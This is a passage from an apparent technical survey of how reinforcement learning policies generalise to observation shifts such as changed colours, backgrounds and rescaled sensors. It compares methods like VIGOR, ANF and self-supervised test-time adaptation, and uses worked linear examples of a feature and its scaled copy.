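Its purpose is to keep the encoder from drifting while the dynamics loss pulls on it. The planner is the same as in TD-MPC2.

### What VIGOR achieved after clean training

Park and colleagues trained every method in the standard, undistracted version of each task and tested it zero-shot. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with 10 random seeds per method. The test protocol came from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for visual generalisation, and covered seven types of change:

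- the colour of the agent's body
- the colour of the background
- a video playing in the background
- the position of the camera
- the position of the light
- the colour of the light
- a light that moves around the agent

On the Control Suite, each type had an easy and a hard version. The Robosuite scenes combined several changes at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the mean return over all these conditions, followed by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. SimGRL is another method that trains with random overlays.

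| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 / 672.2 | 40.2 / 1.7 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626.1 / 739.5 | 41.0 / 15.7 |
| SimGRL | 710.2 / 807.9 | 40.3 / 7.2 |
| SVEA | 726.2 / 815.5 | 82.8 / 38.7 |
| SRM | 752.0 / 834.9 | 91.8 / 50.5 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 / 856.9 | 131.8 / 58.7 |

VIGOR's mean is 3.4% above that of SRM, the next best method, on the Control Suite and 43.6% above it on Robosuite. Much of the Robosuite lead comes from VIGOR's best runs, as the lead in the interquartile mean is only 16.2%. The two methods' confidence intervals also overlap on that measure. About nine tenths of the lead in the mean comes from two of the four tasks, opening a door and putting a peg into a hole. Every method scored very low on the other two, lifting a cube and fitting a nut onto a peg.

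The comparison with TD-MPC2 is more striking, because VIGOR is TD-MPC2 with the three components added. VIGOR's mean return was 30% higher on the Control Suite and more than three times as high on Robosuite. Adding the components to DreamerV3, a model-based algorithm with a different design, raised its mean return from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite.

Strong augmentation often slows learning, but VIGOR needed about as many training episodes as TD-MPC2. On Robosuite, VIGOR took 740 episodes to reach three quarters of TD-MPC2's final training return, whereas the next fastest method took 1,365.

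Park and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using two tasks from each benchmark:

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Weak augmentation only | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Strong augmentation only | 399.4 | 148.6 |
| Weak and strong augmentation on every image | 516.0 | 188.6 |
| No dynamics-level consistency | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| No encoder-level stabilisation | 770.2 | 211.0 |
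| Neither consistency loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |

Adding variation is not enough by itself. A learner that received strongly augmented images but used neither consistency loss did worse than one given only weak augmentation. Strongly augmenting every image cut the Control Suite score by more than half.

When the batch was split unevenly, the best amount of augmentation also depended on the test. A larger weakly augmented part was better on the Control Suite, and a larger strongly augmented part was better on Robosuite, where the changes are more severe. An even split was best on both, but a designer who knows nothing about the test environments has no direct way to find the best ratio.

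### A bound on the test gap

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for making codes consistent. They assume smoothness: small changes in the state, action or code cause at most proportionally small changes in the next state, the reward and the policy's action. For a pure observation shift, their bound on the gap between the test return and the training return reduces to

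|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

Here ϱ is the furthest the shift can move the code of any observation. L_π limits how fast the action changes with the code, L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the action, and a run has T + 1 steps. For example, with L_r = 1, L_π = 2, ϱ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the gap is at most about 10. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the highest possible discounted return is about 100.

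Lyu and colleagues conclude that the designer should concentrate on ϱ, because no one can control the dynamics and starting states of the test environment. A consistency loss reduces ϱ directly, at least for the artificial changes used in training.

However, this formula is too optimistic as a limit on real test returns. The proof compares the rewards of the two policies on the same sequence of states, but a policy that acts differently soon reaches different states. For example, if a cart-pole reward depends only on the pole's angle, the action has no direct effect on the reward, so L_r is 0 and the formula implies that no observation shift can reduce the return. But a shift can cause the policy to push the cart badly, which makes the pole fall later and reduces the return.

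Letting the two runs diverge, under the same smoothness assumptions, gives a larger bound:

|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_π · ϱ · Σ_t γ^t · [ L_r + λ · L_a · (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1) ]

The constant L_a limits how fast the next state changes with the action, and λ limits how fast the reward changes with the state, including the effect of the policy's own response. ν limits how much the difference between the two runs can grow per step. If ν is above 1, the error can grow exponentially, as with the small action errors in the background section. The main conclusion still holds, since the gap is zero when ϱ is zero, but a small ϱ guarantees a small gap only if the system doesn't amplify errors too quickly.

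Lyu and colleagues then checked whether methods that generalise well have stable codes. They recorded runs in clean environments, altered the colours or backgrounds in the recordings, and measured how much each method's codes and actions changed. The codes and actions generally changed less for SODA and SVEA than for DrQ, which generalises poorly.

The walker-stand task was an exception, where DrQ's codes moved less than SVEA's under hard colour changes and hard background videos, but its actions moved more. Distances between codes are hard to compare across networks, since a network could double all its codes and halve the weights applied to them without changing any action. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest the change in actions as a better measure. It covers both ϱ and L_π, although it is still measured on states that the policy visited in the clean environment.

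### Pretraining as borrowed diversity

Pretraining supplies variation from data that other people have already collected. PIE-G, for example, replaces the image encoder in DrQ-v2 with one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The encoder stays fixed while the policy learns the task. The photographs show objects against many backgrounds and in many kinds of light, so an encoder trained to classify them may produce similar features for a walking robot when the sky behind it changes.

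Lyu and colleagues found that PIE-G's actions changed less than DrQ's in most conditions. This seems to be partly because PIE-G's policy responds less sharply to changes in the code. On walker-walk with background videos, the largest squared change in action per squared change in code was 7.8 for PIE-G and 24 for DrQ. However, PIE-G's codes changed about as much as DrQ's under hard background videos on walker-walk, and more on walker-stand.

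Pretraining and augmentation overlap. VIGOR's overlays also bring outside photographs into training, but through the images instead of the encoder. Lyu and colleagues tested SVEA with random convolution because they thought the overlay version, which needs external images, overlapped with PIE-G. DG2A produces its augmented images with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator.

Pretraining on outside data helps only with the kinds of variation those data contain. It also trains only the encoder, so the policy on top still learns from one environment and can rely on any spurious feature the encoder represents. Fine-tuning the encoder in that environment may also reduce the stability it had after pretraining, a risk PIE-G avoids by keeping the encoder fixed.

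Numerical observations usually have no comparable outside data for pretraining. Photographs from different sources share edges, objects and lighting, but the seventh number in one robot's observation has no relation to the seventh number in another's. Rescaled numbers also have no appearance that a pretrained network could recognise.

### Does the augmentation resemble the test?

A sceptic can object that augmentation succeeds because the designer has guessed what will change at test time. Training on images blended with photographs prepares a policy well for a video background, but success on that test might be weak evidence that the policy can handle other changes.

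Several of VIGOR's results support this objection. SimGRL, whose training concentrates on disturbed backgrounds, scored highest on hard background videos, although VIGOR did better overall. When Park and colleagues rotated the camera, a change that none of the augmentations imitate, every method's performance fell sharply and none could control the robot reliably.

In reply, they replaced the overlay with random convolution or with SRM on three Control Suite tasks (finger-spin, cheetah-run and walker-walk). Zero-shot performance stayed strong with the overlay and with both replacements. They conclude that consistency between codes drives the robustness, whichever augmentation is used.

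This conclusion is too strong. The result does show that the method can work without photographs, which answers the charge that everything depends on overlays. But in another of their comparisons, which broke down results on the same three tasks by type of change, the version with random convolution did well when colours changed and much worse with background videos, as the sceptic would predict. Removing strong augmentation altogether also reduced the Robosuite score by more than half. Consistency losses seem to make good use of any augmentation, but the choice of augmentation still affects which changes the policy can handle.

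VIGOR's good results under changed lighting are less clear evidence of generalisation than they may appear. Overlaying a photograph during training doesn't imitate a moving lamp, but it does change the colour and brightness of every pixel. A harder test would train only with augmentations that don't resemble the test changes, and would report results for each type of change separately.

### Whether the results count as single-domain

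By the usual definition, VIGOR does single-domain generalisation, because the definition restricts the number of training environments and not the designer's knowledge.

Other cases are less clear. Domain randomisation changes the scene itself, so the policy is trained in several environments, even if one program produces them all. A pretrained encoder fits the definition if it was trained on unrelated photographs. But if the pretraining data show the same robot doing similar tasks from many camera positions, the learner has already had access to other environments.

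These results can't show how much can be learned from one environment's data, because the information about which changes are harmless came from the designer or from other data. The same would be true of scaled copies. If a designer multiplied them by random factors during training, the learner could pass the test using recordings from a single environment, but the designer would have supplied the answer that the learner was supposed to find.

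## The view that the learner can be built to ignore or adapt to the change

Another group of methods changes the learner instead of augmenting its training data. Some of these methods rely on a network or training procedure that favours the right inputs without any information about which ones they are. Others let the policy adapt once it is running in the new environment, since it may depend on the wrong inputs.

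### Observational overfitting

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) use "observational overfitting" to mean that a policy relies on features of the observation that are unrelated to the underlying dynamics. They trained policies on 47 levels of the video game Sonic and found that the policies attended to the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. A policy that received only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

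To study the effect in isolation, they used the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation

o = (W_c·s, W_θ·s)

The matrix W_c is the same in every level, and W_θ is drawn at random for each level. Neither matrix loses any information about the state s. By default the first block has 100 numbers and the second has 1,000. The second block contains the whole state in a code that changes from level to level, so it is irrelevant only in the sense that the policy doesn't need it. A scaled copy is similar in that it contains one variable multiplied by a factor that changes.

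Let P be the best policy for someone who knows s. With one training level, every matrix of the form

K = [α·P·W_cᵀ, (1 − α)·P·W_θᵀ]

produces exactly the right actions, whatever the value of α. Only α = 1 works in other levels.

Song and colleagues worked out which solution gradient descent finds in a simplified problem with a single action, where the aim is to cancel a random starting state. If all the weights start at zero and there is one training level, α comes out as one half. In a new level, the second block contributes nothing useful on average, so the policy cancels only half of the state. For m training levels, n state variables and p changing inputs, their formula for the expected test cost, as a share of the cost of doing nothing, simplifies to

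(1 + n·m/p) / (m + 1)²

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, this is 25% for one level, 11% for two and 0.9% for ten. The proof assumes that the training levels use mutually orthogonal codes.

Random initial weights add a second error. The data from one level cover only 10 of the 1,010 directions in which each row of K can vary, and training never changes the weights in the other directions. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, this error adds about 75 to the expected cost, compared with a total of only 5 for doing nothing. Training on ten levels would reduce the extra cost only to 50, but making the initial weights a hundred times smaller would make it negligible. An environment identifier that is constant in training causes trouble for a similar reason, so small initial weights on the inputs are a simple precaution there too.

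### Larger networks

In the full problem, with many time steps, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of changing inputs. Song and colleagues then replaced K with a product of several matrices, and also tried widening a two-matrix version. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the larger policies could not represent any policy that a single matrix couldn't, but their gaps were smaller and the product had a smaller norm.

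The proposed explanation is implicit regularisation. Many solutions fit the training data equally well, and a network's parameterisation affects which one gradient descent reaches. In this case, the extra layers biased gradient descent towards solutions with smaller weights.

A policy with small weights can still rely on the wrong inputs. Suppose a policy receives a variable and a copy of it multiplied by 2, and the correct action equals the variable. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights puts 0.2 on the original and 0.4 on the copy, so four fifths of the action comes from the copy.

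The results for neural networks on standard control tasks were mixed. Song and colleagues gave each policy 30 stable inputs and 100 changing ones, and trained it on 10 levels. Extra layers helped on CartPole with tanh units, and extra width helped on Swimmer with ReLU units. On some tasks, test performance hardly improved during training.

In a further test, convolutional networks received only the changing part of the image, so they could succeed only by memorising each level's code. The smallest of three networks could do this for 30 levels but not 50, the middle one for 2 but not 5, and the largest not even for 2. The largest network also generalised best when the stable part was visible, which suggests that its structure makes level-specific codes hard to use.

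Network size alone does not reliably predict test performance. Trained on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game, network designs from image recognition nearly all reached the maximum training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5. Three versions of the same design with 50, 101 and 152 layers had test scores of 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

In all of these experiments, the irrelevant features were present during training, and only their relation to the state changed during testing. Apart from the theory about training on one level, the evidence is mostly about policies trained on several.

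### Swapping features inside the network

Bertoin and Rachelson propose CLOP, a layer added after the last convolution of an image network. During training, the layer visits the positions of the feature map in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps the contents of each with those of a neighbour. The layer is inactive at test time. They reason that a good action usually remains good if an object moves slightly, whereas a spurious association with a background feature at one exact position becomes less reliable.

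After training on 200 levels of each of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, agents using CLOP had a higher average return on unseen levels than ordinary PPO agents in 13 games and a lower one in three. The largest gain was in BigFish, from 4.3 with PPO to 19.2 with CLOP.

The paper's only result with a single training domain is for image classification. A network trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits correctly classified 81.6% of the digits in another collection, USPS. CLOP raised this to 91.2%, while two common regularisation methods, dropout and batch normalisation, lowered it to 77.7% and 65.6%. CLOP depends on the layout of an image and has no obvious equivalent for a list of sensor readings, where neighbouring numbers may be unrelated.

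### Moving connections away from noise inputs

In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) tried to make the network select its own inputs when observations are lists of numbers. They added Gaussian noise inputs, redrawn at every step, to the observations in four simulated robot tasks, so that noise made up 80%, 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of each observation. At 99%, the HalfCheetah observation grows from 17 inputs to 1,700.

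Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF) starts with a first layer that has a fifth of the possible connections, placed at random. With 256 units in the next layer, each input begins with about 51 connections. Every 1,000 time steps, ANF removes the 5% of connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number at random positions, with weights of zero. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow stronger and survive, while those to noise stay weak and get removed.

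The table gives average returns with 90% noise, for the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 with and without ANF.

| Task | Original inputs | Inputs with noise added | TD3 | TD3 with ANF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 376 | 3,760 | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 170 | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 170 | 3,555 | 4,622 |
| Hopper | 11 | 110 | 2,942 | 3,330 |

The improvement is largest on Humanoid, where ordinary TD3 barely learned the task. Counts from HalfCheetah show that connections moved from the noise towards the original inputs during training. Part of the benefit comes from sparsity itself, since on Humanoid a version with fixed connections also did better than ordinary TD3, though clearly worse than full ANF.

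Returns also depend on the kind of noise. With 98% noise on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic's return was 6,124 without ANF and 9,250 with it. When the noise had a mean of 4 instead of 0, the returns fell to −35 and 637, respectively.

All the noise was present from the start of training, so these results show that a learner can discover which of its inputs are useless, but they do not show that it can cope with new ones. Grooten and colleagues also shuffled all the inputs every million steps. Returns dropped sharply after each shuffle. ANF recovered faster than the ordinary networks, but only by training further with rewards in the new arrangement.

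Scaled copies would be harder to filter out than noise. Grooten and colleagues explain the filtering with a linear example in which the target depends on x₁ and the second input, x₂, is noise. Near the solution, the gradient for the noise weight w₂ is about w₂·x₂², so each training step moves w₂ towards zero. If x₂ is instead an exact copy of x₁ scaled by k, the gradient is zero wherever w₁ + k·w₂ equals the correct weight for x₁, so training does not shrink the weight on the copy. ANF might remove the original instead if its weight were smaller than the copy's.

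### One module shared by all inputs

An ordinary network has separate weights for each input position, so it can't accept an extra input, and it fails if someone changes the order. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, removed this dependence by sending every input through a copy of the same small module. Each module receives one number from the observation, together with the policy's previous action, and has its own memory. It produces a key, which describes what kind of signal the input seems to be. An attention mechanism then combines the inputs into a code of fixed length:

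m = σ(Q·W_q·(K·W_k)ᵀ / √d)·V

The rows of K are the keys and V contains the raw inputs. The matrix Q contains fixed vectors, W_q and W_k are learned weights, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and σ is the tanh function. Every number in the code m is a weighted sum over the inputs, so reordering the inputs does not change m.

The previous action is included because values alone may not identify an input. A walking robot's joint angles have similar ranges and change in similar ways, but the motor command that moves each knee distinguishes the left from the right.

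Tang and Ha trained this policy on a difficult version of cart-pole swing-up, using only the five original inputs. They then tested it with the inputs shuffled, with every input duplicated, and with five channels of noise added. The table compares its average score over 1,000 episodes with those of ordinary networks.

| Policy | Five inputs | Shuffled | Each input duplicated | Five inputs and five of noise |
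|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on 5 inputs | 593 | 38 | – | – |
| Ordinary network, trained on 10 inputs | – | – | 593 | 137 |
| Shared modules, trained on 5 inputs | 472 | 471 | 471 | 461 |

The extra inputs in Tang and Ha's experiment first appeared at test, whereas the noise in Grooten and colleagues' main experiments was already present in training. The shared modules ignored the extra inputs almost completely. However, the design lowers the score in the ordinary environment, which Tang and Ha attribute to the time the modules need at the start of each episode to identify their inputs.

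The network in the second row had ten inputs, five of them exact duplicates of the others. Its score fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced the duplicates, so it had evidently come to depend on them even though it didn't need them.

These tests don't include copies at other scales. A module that identifies an input by how it responds to actions might well mistake a copy multiplied by 3 for the original, since both respond in the same pattern, and then pass on a value three times too large. Even when the copies are exact, duplicating every input doubles the code with tanh weights, so anyone repeating the test should check whether the code needs rescaling.

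### Working out a sensor's scale

Ignoring inputs is no help when someone rescales the original sensor, since no better input remains. The policy has to find out the factor, and it can do so from the effects of its own actions. Suppose a system has one state variable with the dynamics

s' = A·s + B·u

where u is the action, and the sensor reports y = k·s. Multiplying the first equation by k gives

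y' = A·y + k·B·u

The factor has no effect on how one reading leads to the next, but it does change how strongly the readings respond to an action. A learner that knows A and B from training can therefore solve for it:

k = (y' − A·y) / (B·u)

For example, let A = 1.1 and B = 1. The sensor reads 1, the policy applies u = −0.5, and the next reading is 0.1. Without the action, the next reading would have been 1.1, so the action changed it by −1.0. An unscaled sensor would have shown a change of −0.5, so the scaling factor is 2.

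A policy cannot estimate k if it takes no action, because the factor drops out when u = 0. Noise also makes k hard to estimate when actions are weak. If each reading in the example had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of k from this one step would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and halving the action's strength would double that. The policy would have to average over several steps.

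The learner also can't tell from the readings whether k or B has changed. A motor twice as strong would produce exactly the same readings with the old sensor. This doesn't matter for steering the state to zero, because the best action is −A·y/(k·B) in both cases. It would matter if the task had limits in real units, such as the end of the track.

### Why an unknown factor calls for memory

When the factor is unknown, a single reading doesn't determine the state. For the policy, the factor is a hidden part of the state, so the problem is partially observable, and the best action may depend on earlier readings and actions as well as the current reading.

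For example, suppose the factor in the same system may be 1 or 2 and the aim is to bring the state to zero. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for factor 1: u = −1.1·y | Zero after one step | State changes sign and grows by 10% at every step |
| Fixed compromise: u = −0.73·y | State shrinks to 37% at every step | State shrinks to 37% at every step |
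| Compromise first, then infer k | Zero after two steps | Zero after two steps |

Training at factor 1 alone favours the first policy, which is perfect there but unstable at factor 2. The third policy is slower in training but better overall, and data from only one environment give the learner no basis for choosing it. Adding memory to the network isn't enough, because training doesn't reward the network for estimating a quantity that never varies.

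### Updating the policy after deployment

A network can keep training in the new environment if its loss needs no reward. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) divides the policy into an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into an action. A second head takes the features of two successive images and predicts the action taken between them. During training, the learner improves the policy and the prediction together. After deployment, it takes one gradient step on the prediction error at every time step, updating the encoder and the prediction head but not the action head.

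Hansen and colleagues chose to predict the action rather than the next set of features, because an encoder could make the features perfectly predictable by giving every image the same ones.

The rescaled sensor shows why this can work. Suppose an adjustable weight w, equal to 1 in training, sits between the sensor and the rest of the policy. The prediction head learns to estimate the action as (w·y' − A·w·y)/B. After the sensor's scale doubles (k = 2), it estimates −1 for an action that was −0.5. Its squared error is smallest when w = 1/k = 0.5, which also restores the correct scale for the action head.

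The same updates could correct a policy that relies on a scaled copy. The policy in the background section's example puts a weight of 0.5 on the original and 0.5 on a copy whose factor changes from 1 to 3. Gradient steps on the prediction error change these weights to 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1. The policy still depends on the copy, but it acts correctly until the factor changes again.

This calculation assumes that the prediction head stays fixed. If training also updates the head, it can compensate for part of the factor, and the action head receives features that are still too large. Hansen and colleagues found a negligible difference between fixing and updating the prediction head in their experiments.

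The policies learned from camera images of simulated control tasks in one environment and were tested with random colours. The table gives average returns for soft actor-critic (SAC), SAC with domain randomisation over 100 colours, and the proposed network with and without the updates.

| Task | SAC | With randomised colours | Updates off | Updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 414 | 594 | 406 | 468 |
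| Walker, stand | 719 | 715 | 743 | 797 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 592 | 647 | 585 | 630 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 857 | 867 | 835 | 848 |
| Ball in cup | 411 | 470 | 471 | 563 |
| Finger, spin | 626 | 465 | 757 | 803 |
| Finger, turn | 270 | 167 | 283 | 304 |
| Cheetah, run | 154 | 145 | 121 | 159 |
| Reacher | 163 | 105 | 201 | 214 |

The updates raised the average return on all nine tasks. Several of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistency across tasks is better evidence than the gain on any one task. Domain randomisation did better on only three tasks, even though it trained on colours drawn from a less varied version of the test distribution. Hansen and colleagues report an improvement in 31 of 36 environments across all their experiments, which included moving backgrounds, a maze and a real robot arm.

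On the walking task, the benefit also grew with time. The updates increased the return by 44% in episodes ten times as long as normal, compared with 15% at the normal length. On cart-pole balancing, however, the return in long episodes fell slightly, from 7,746 to 7,670.

Whether this counts as zero-shot evaluation is debatable. The policy receives no reward and no practice runs, and the updates described in the paper stop when the episode ends. In that respect it resembles a policy with memory. But its weights change in response to data from the test environment, which a strict reading of the definition excludes.

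### Learning to adapt from varied training

A policy can also learn during training to infer what has changed. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and similar properties were, trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the remaining 100 or so.

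During training, one policy receives these properties directly and compresses them into a short code. A second network learns to predict the code from recent observations and actions, and the driving policy uses that prediction during testing. SPARC trains both at once, while an earlier method, RMA, trained them one after the other. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap on two tracks.

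| Policy's inputs at test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 95.2% | 81.9% |
| Current observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% |
| SPARC: the same, with a predicted code | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| Current observation and true properties | 90.9% | 89.6% |

SPARC completed the most laps overall among the policies without access to the cars' properties. On a third track, however, the policy that used only the current observation also finished with every car and was slightly faster. At Grand Valley, simply adding a history to the inputs made the results worse, and so did supplying the cars' true properties. Extra information about the environment can cause overfitting when the test cars lie outside the range seen in training.

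This is only indirect evidence about observation shifts, because the cars differ in their dynamics, not in how the policy observes them. The same approach should work for an unknown sensor factor, which also shows up in the response to actions. But SPARC had about 400 cars to learn from, and the prediction network would similarly need training examples with many different sensor factors, which would have to come from several environments or from augmentation.

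### Acting on reward alone

*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) removes the observation and gives the policy only its past rewards and actions. An observation shift leaves the reward unchanged, so it can't affect such a policy.

For this to work, the reward has to contain enough information about the state. Suppose an agent has to move along a line to a target, and its reward falls with distance from the target. A single reward gives the distance but not the direction, so the agent has to take a step and turn round if the reward drops. In two dimensions it needs at least two exploratory moves, and the difficulty grows quickly with more dimensions. With a fixed length of history, the policy achieved 99% of the maximum reward in one dimension, 88% in four and 57% in six, while a policy that received the state stayed at about 99% in all of them.

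Byrd and colleagues support this with a bound on the loss in value, L·ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in reconstructing the state from the history and L limits how fast the optimal value changes with the state. They expect ε to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof has a gap, because limiting how fast the optimal value changes doesn't by itself limit the loss in value from an action chosen for a slightly wrong state. If the value of each fixed action also has such a limit, a similar bound holds with a larger constant.

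The policy was a network with memory, trained with an added loss that pulls its actions towards those of an expert with access to the full observation. It reached 95% of the performance of a state-based policy on moving a point to a target, 66% on cart-pole and 70% on a car-racing game. Cart-pole is difficult for this approach because the main part of the reward is the cosine of the pole's angle, which is the same for left and right leans and drops by only about 0.1% for a lean of 0.05 radians. In another comparison on cart-pole, the reward-based policy scored 836 against 915, or 91%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from the 66%.

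Changing the colours of the images left scores roughly the same, which was inevitable because the policy never receives the images. A more useful result was that the racing policy transferred without retraining from a flat view of the track to a three-dimensional one, and to a simulated mobile robot in scans of real buildings.

This approach requires a reward that is available wherever the policy runs and informative at nearly every step. In the building scans, the program computed the reward from the robot's position relative to a recorded route, so a real robot would need a way of locating itself that still worked after the change. That would depend on sensors, which an observation shift could also affect.

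Byrd and colleagues suggest two ways to do without the true reward after deployment. The first is to use the reward-based policy as a teacher in the new environment, supplying the correct actions to a student that learns from the new images. In the three-dimensional racing game, the student came close to optimal performance within 70,000 steps and needed no reward afterwards. The second is to estimate the reward from the new observations. With 100,000 samples of cart-pole images, a policy that used estimated rewards scored 736, while a state-based policy that used estimated states scored 189, no better than random. Both methods need a lot of reward-labelled data from the new environment, so neither is zero-shot.

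## Whether one environment can separate a feature from its scaled copy

Most methods that make a policy tolerate changed inputs rely on something beyond one environment's recordings, such as a second environment, artificial variation or readings taken after deployment. Chen and colleagues argue that DIGIC can find the causal features from those recordings alone. When one input is a scaled copy of another, this depends on whether the recordings contain any evidence of which one the expert used.

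### A linear example

The following example is a simplified illustration, and its arithmetic doesn't come from any of the papers. A state variable s varies around zero with variance 1, and the expert acts in proportion to it:

u = −K·s

The learner receives s and a copy m·s, and fits

u = −(a·s + b·m·s) = −(a + b·m)·s

The sum a + b·m is the policy's gain, or how hard it pushes per unit of s. The correct gain is K, whatever the value of m.

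If the training environment has m = 1, every pair of weights with a + b = K reproduces the expert. The pair a = K, b = 0 stays correct in every environment, but other pairs fail when m changes. At m = 3, the pair a = 0, b = K has a gain of 3K, and the pair a = 5K, b = −4K has a gain of −7K, so it pushes hard in the wrong direction. More demonstrations from the training environment don't help, because each one gives the same equation, a + b = K.

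A learner that starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient reaches a = b = K/2, because identical inputs get identical updates. Its gain is K(1 + m)/2, which is twice the correct value at m = 3 and a quarter of it at m = −0.5.

As in the earlier cart-pole calculation, adding demonstrations at m = 2 leaves a = K, b = 0 as the only exact fit.

The problem with one factor isn't limited to linear policies. Suppose a second expert applies the same rule to the copy instead of the original. At m = 1, the two experts produce identical recordings. At m = 3, the first still plays −K·s, but the second plays −3K·s. Any learner trained at m = 1, causal or not, receives the same data from either expert, so its policy will be wrong at m = 3 for at least one of them. The order of events doesn't help either, because the copy's next value depends on its current value and the action in the same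 way as the original's.

### When the original is noisy

Zhang and colleagues made their test harder by adding noise to the original variable and leaving the copy clean. In the linear example, let the noise have variance v, while the expert still acts on the true s. The average squared error at factor m is then

(K − a − b·m)² + a²·v

When training uses only m = 1, the minimum is at a = 0 and b = K for any v above zero. This breaks the tie but puts all the weight on the wrong input, so the gain at test is K·m.

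Pooling equal amounts of data from m = 1 and m = 2 gives

a = K/(1 + 10v)

b = 3(K − a)/5

The table gives the weights and the resulting gains as multiples of K.

| Training factors | Noise variance v | a | b | Gain at m = 3 | Gain at m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Any above 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
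| 1 and 2 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1.73 | −0.18 |

When there is little noise, plain training on the pooled data removes nearly all the dependence on the copy, without an environment classifier or an invariance penalty. Most of this reduction comes from including data with a second scale factor. If an experiment compares an invariance method trained on two environments with behaviour cloning trained on one, some of the method's apparent advantage will therefore come from the extra data. The fair baseline is ordinary training on the same pooled data, which Zhang and colleagues included.

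Pooling isn't enough when the noise is large relative to the signal, and this ratio can change during a run. If Zhang and colleagues' noise level of 0.01 is a variance, then v = 0.01 while the pole's angular velocity varies by about 1 radian per second, but v rises to 1 once the pole is nearly upright and the velocity varies by only about 0.1 radians per second.

Ignoring the copy also has a drawback when the original is this noisy. At v = 1, the best policy that uses only the original has an average squared error of 0.50K² in every environment. The pooled policy's error is only slightly higher at m = 3 (0.54K²) but much higher at m = −0.5 (1.40K²). A test at m = 3 alone may therefore barely reveal that a policy relies on the copy, while a test that changes the sign of m shows it clearly.

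The noise-free case is harder to explain, because soft actor-critic still failed there even though b = 0 fits the pooled data perfectly. One possible cause is slow learning. In the linear example, plain gradient descent corrects the overall gain about 47 times faster than it moves weight from the copy to the original. If training stops after the fast phase, the policy has a weight of about 0.28K on the original and 0.45K on the copy, which gives a gain of 1.62K at m = 3. The environment identifier and the difficulty of learning from rewards may also matter.

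### Why an exact copy breaks faithfulness

DIGIC requires each direct cause to help predict the action even when the other inputs are known. A cause with an exact copy among those inputs doesn't meet this requirement, because neither one improves the prediction once the other is known.

In the causal graph, arrows run from the original feature to its copy and to the action. The graph implies that the action is independent of the copy given the original. Because the copy is an exact multiple of the original, the action is also independent of the original given the copy. The graph doesn't imply this second independence, so faithfulness fails.

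The usual textbook violation is a numerical coincidence. In an example from *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), two paths cancel exactly, and a slight change in the strength of either would restore the dependence. But the violation caused by a copy remains under any change in K or m, as long as m isn't zero.

An appendix to *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows what the PC algorithm, a standard method, does when one variable is an exact function of another. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if the pair is independent given other variables. In the appendix's example, X causes Y and Y causes Z, with Y an exact function of X. The algorithm deletes the line between Y and Z because X makes Y redundant, and the line between X and Z because Y makes X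 redundant. If an expert's recordings contained a feature and its scaled copy, the algorithm would likewise delete the lines from both to the expert's action, as if the expert used neither.

The underlying logical rule is the intersection property, by which an action that is independent of A given B, and of B given A, is also independent of the two together. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that this property doesn't always hold. It fails, for example, when B is an exact copy of A.

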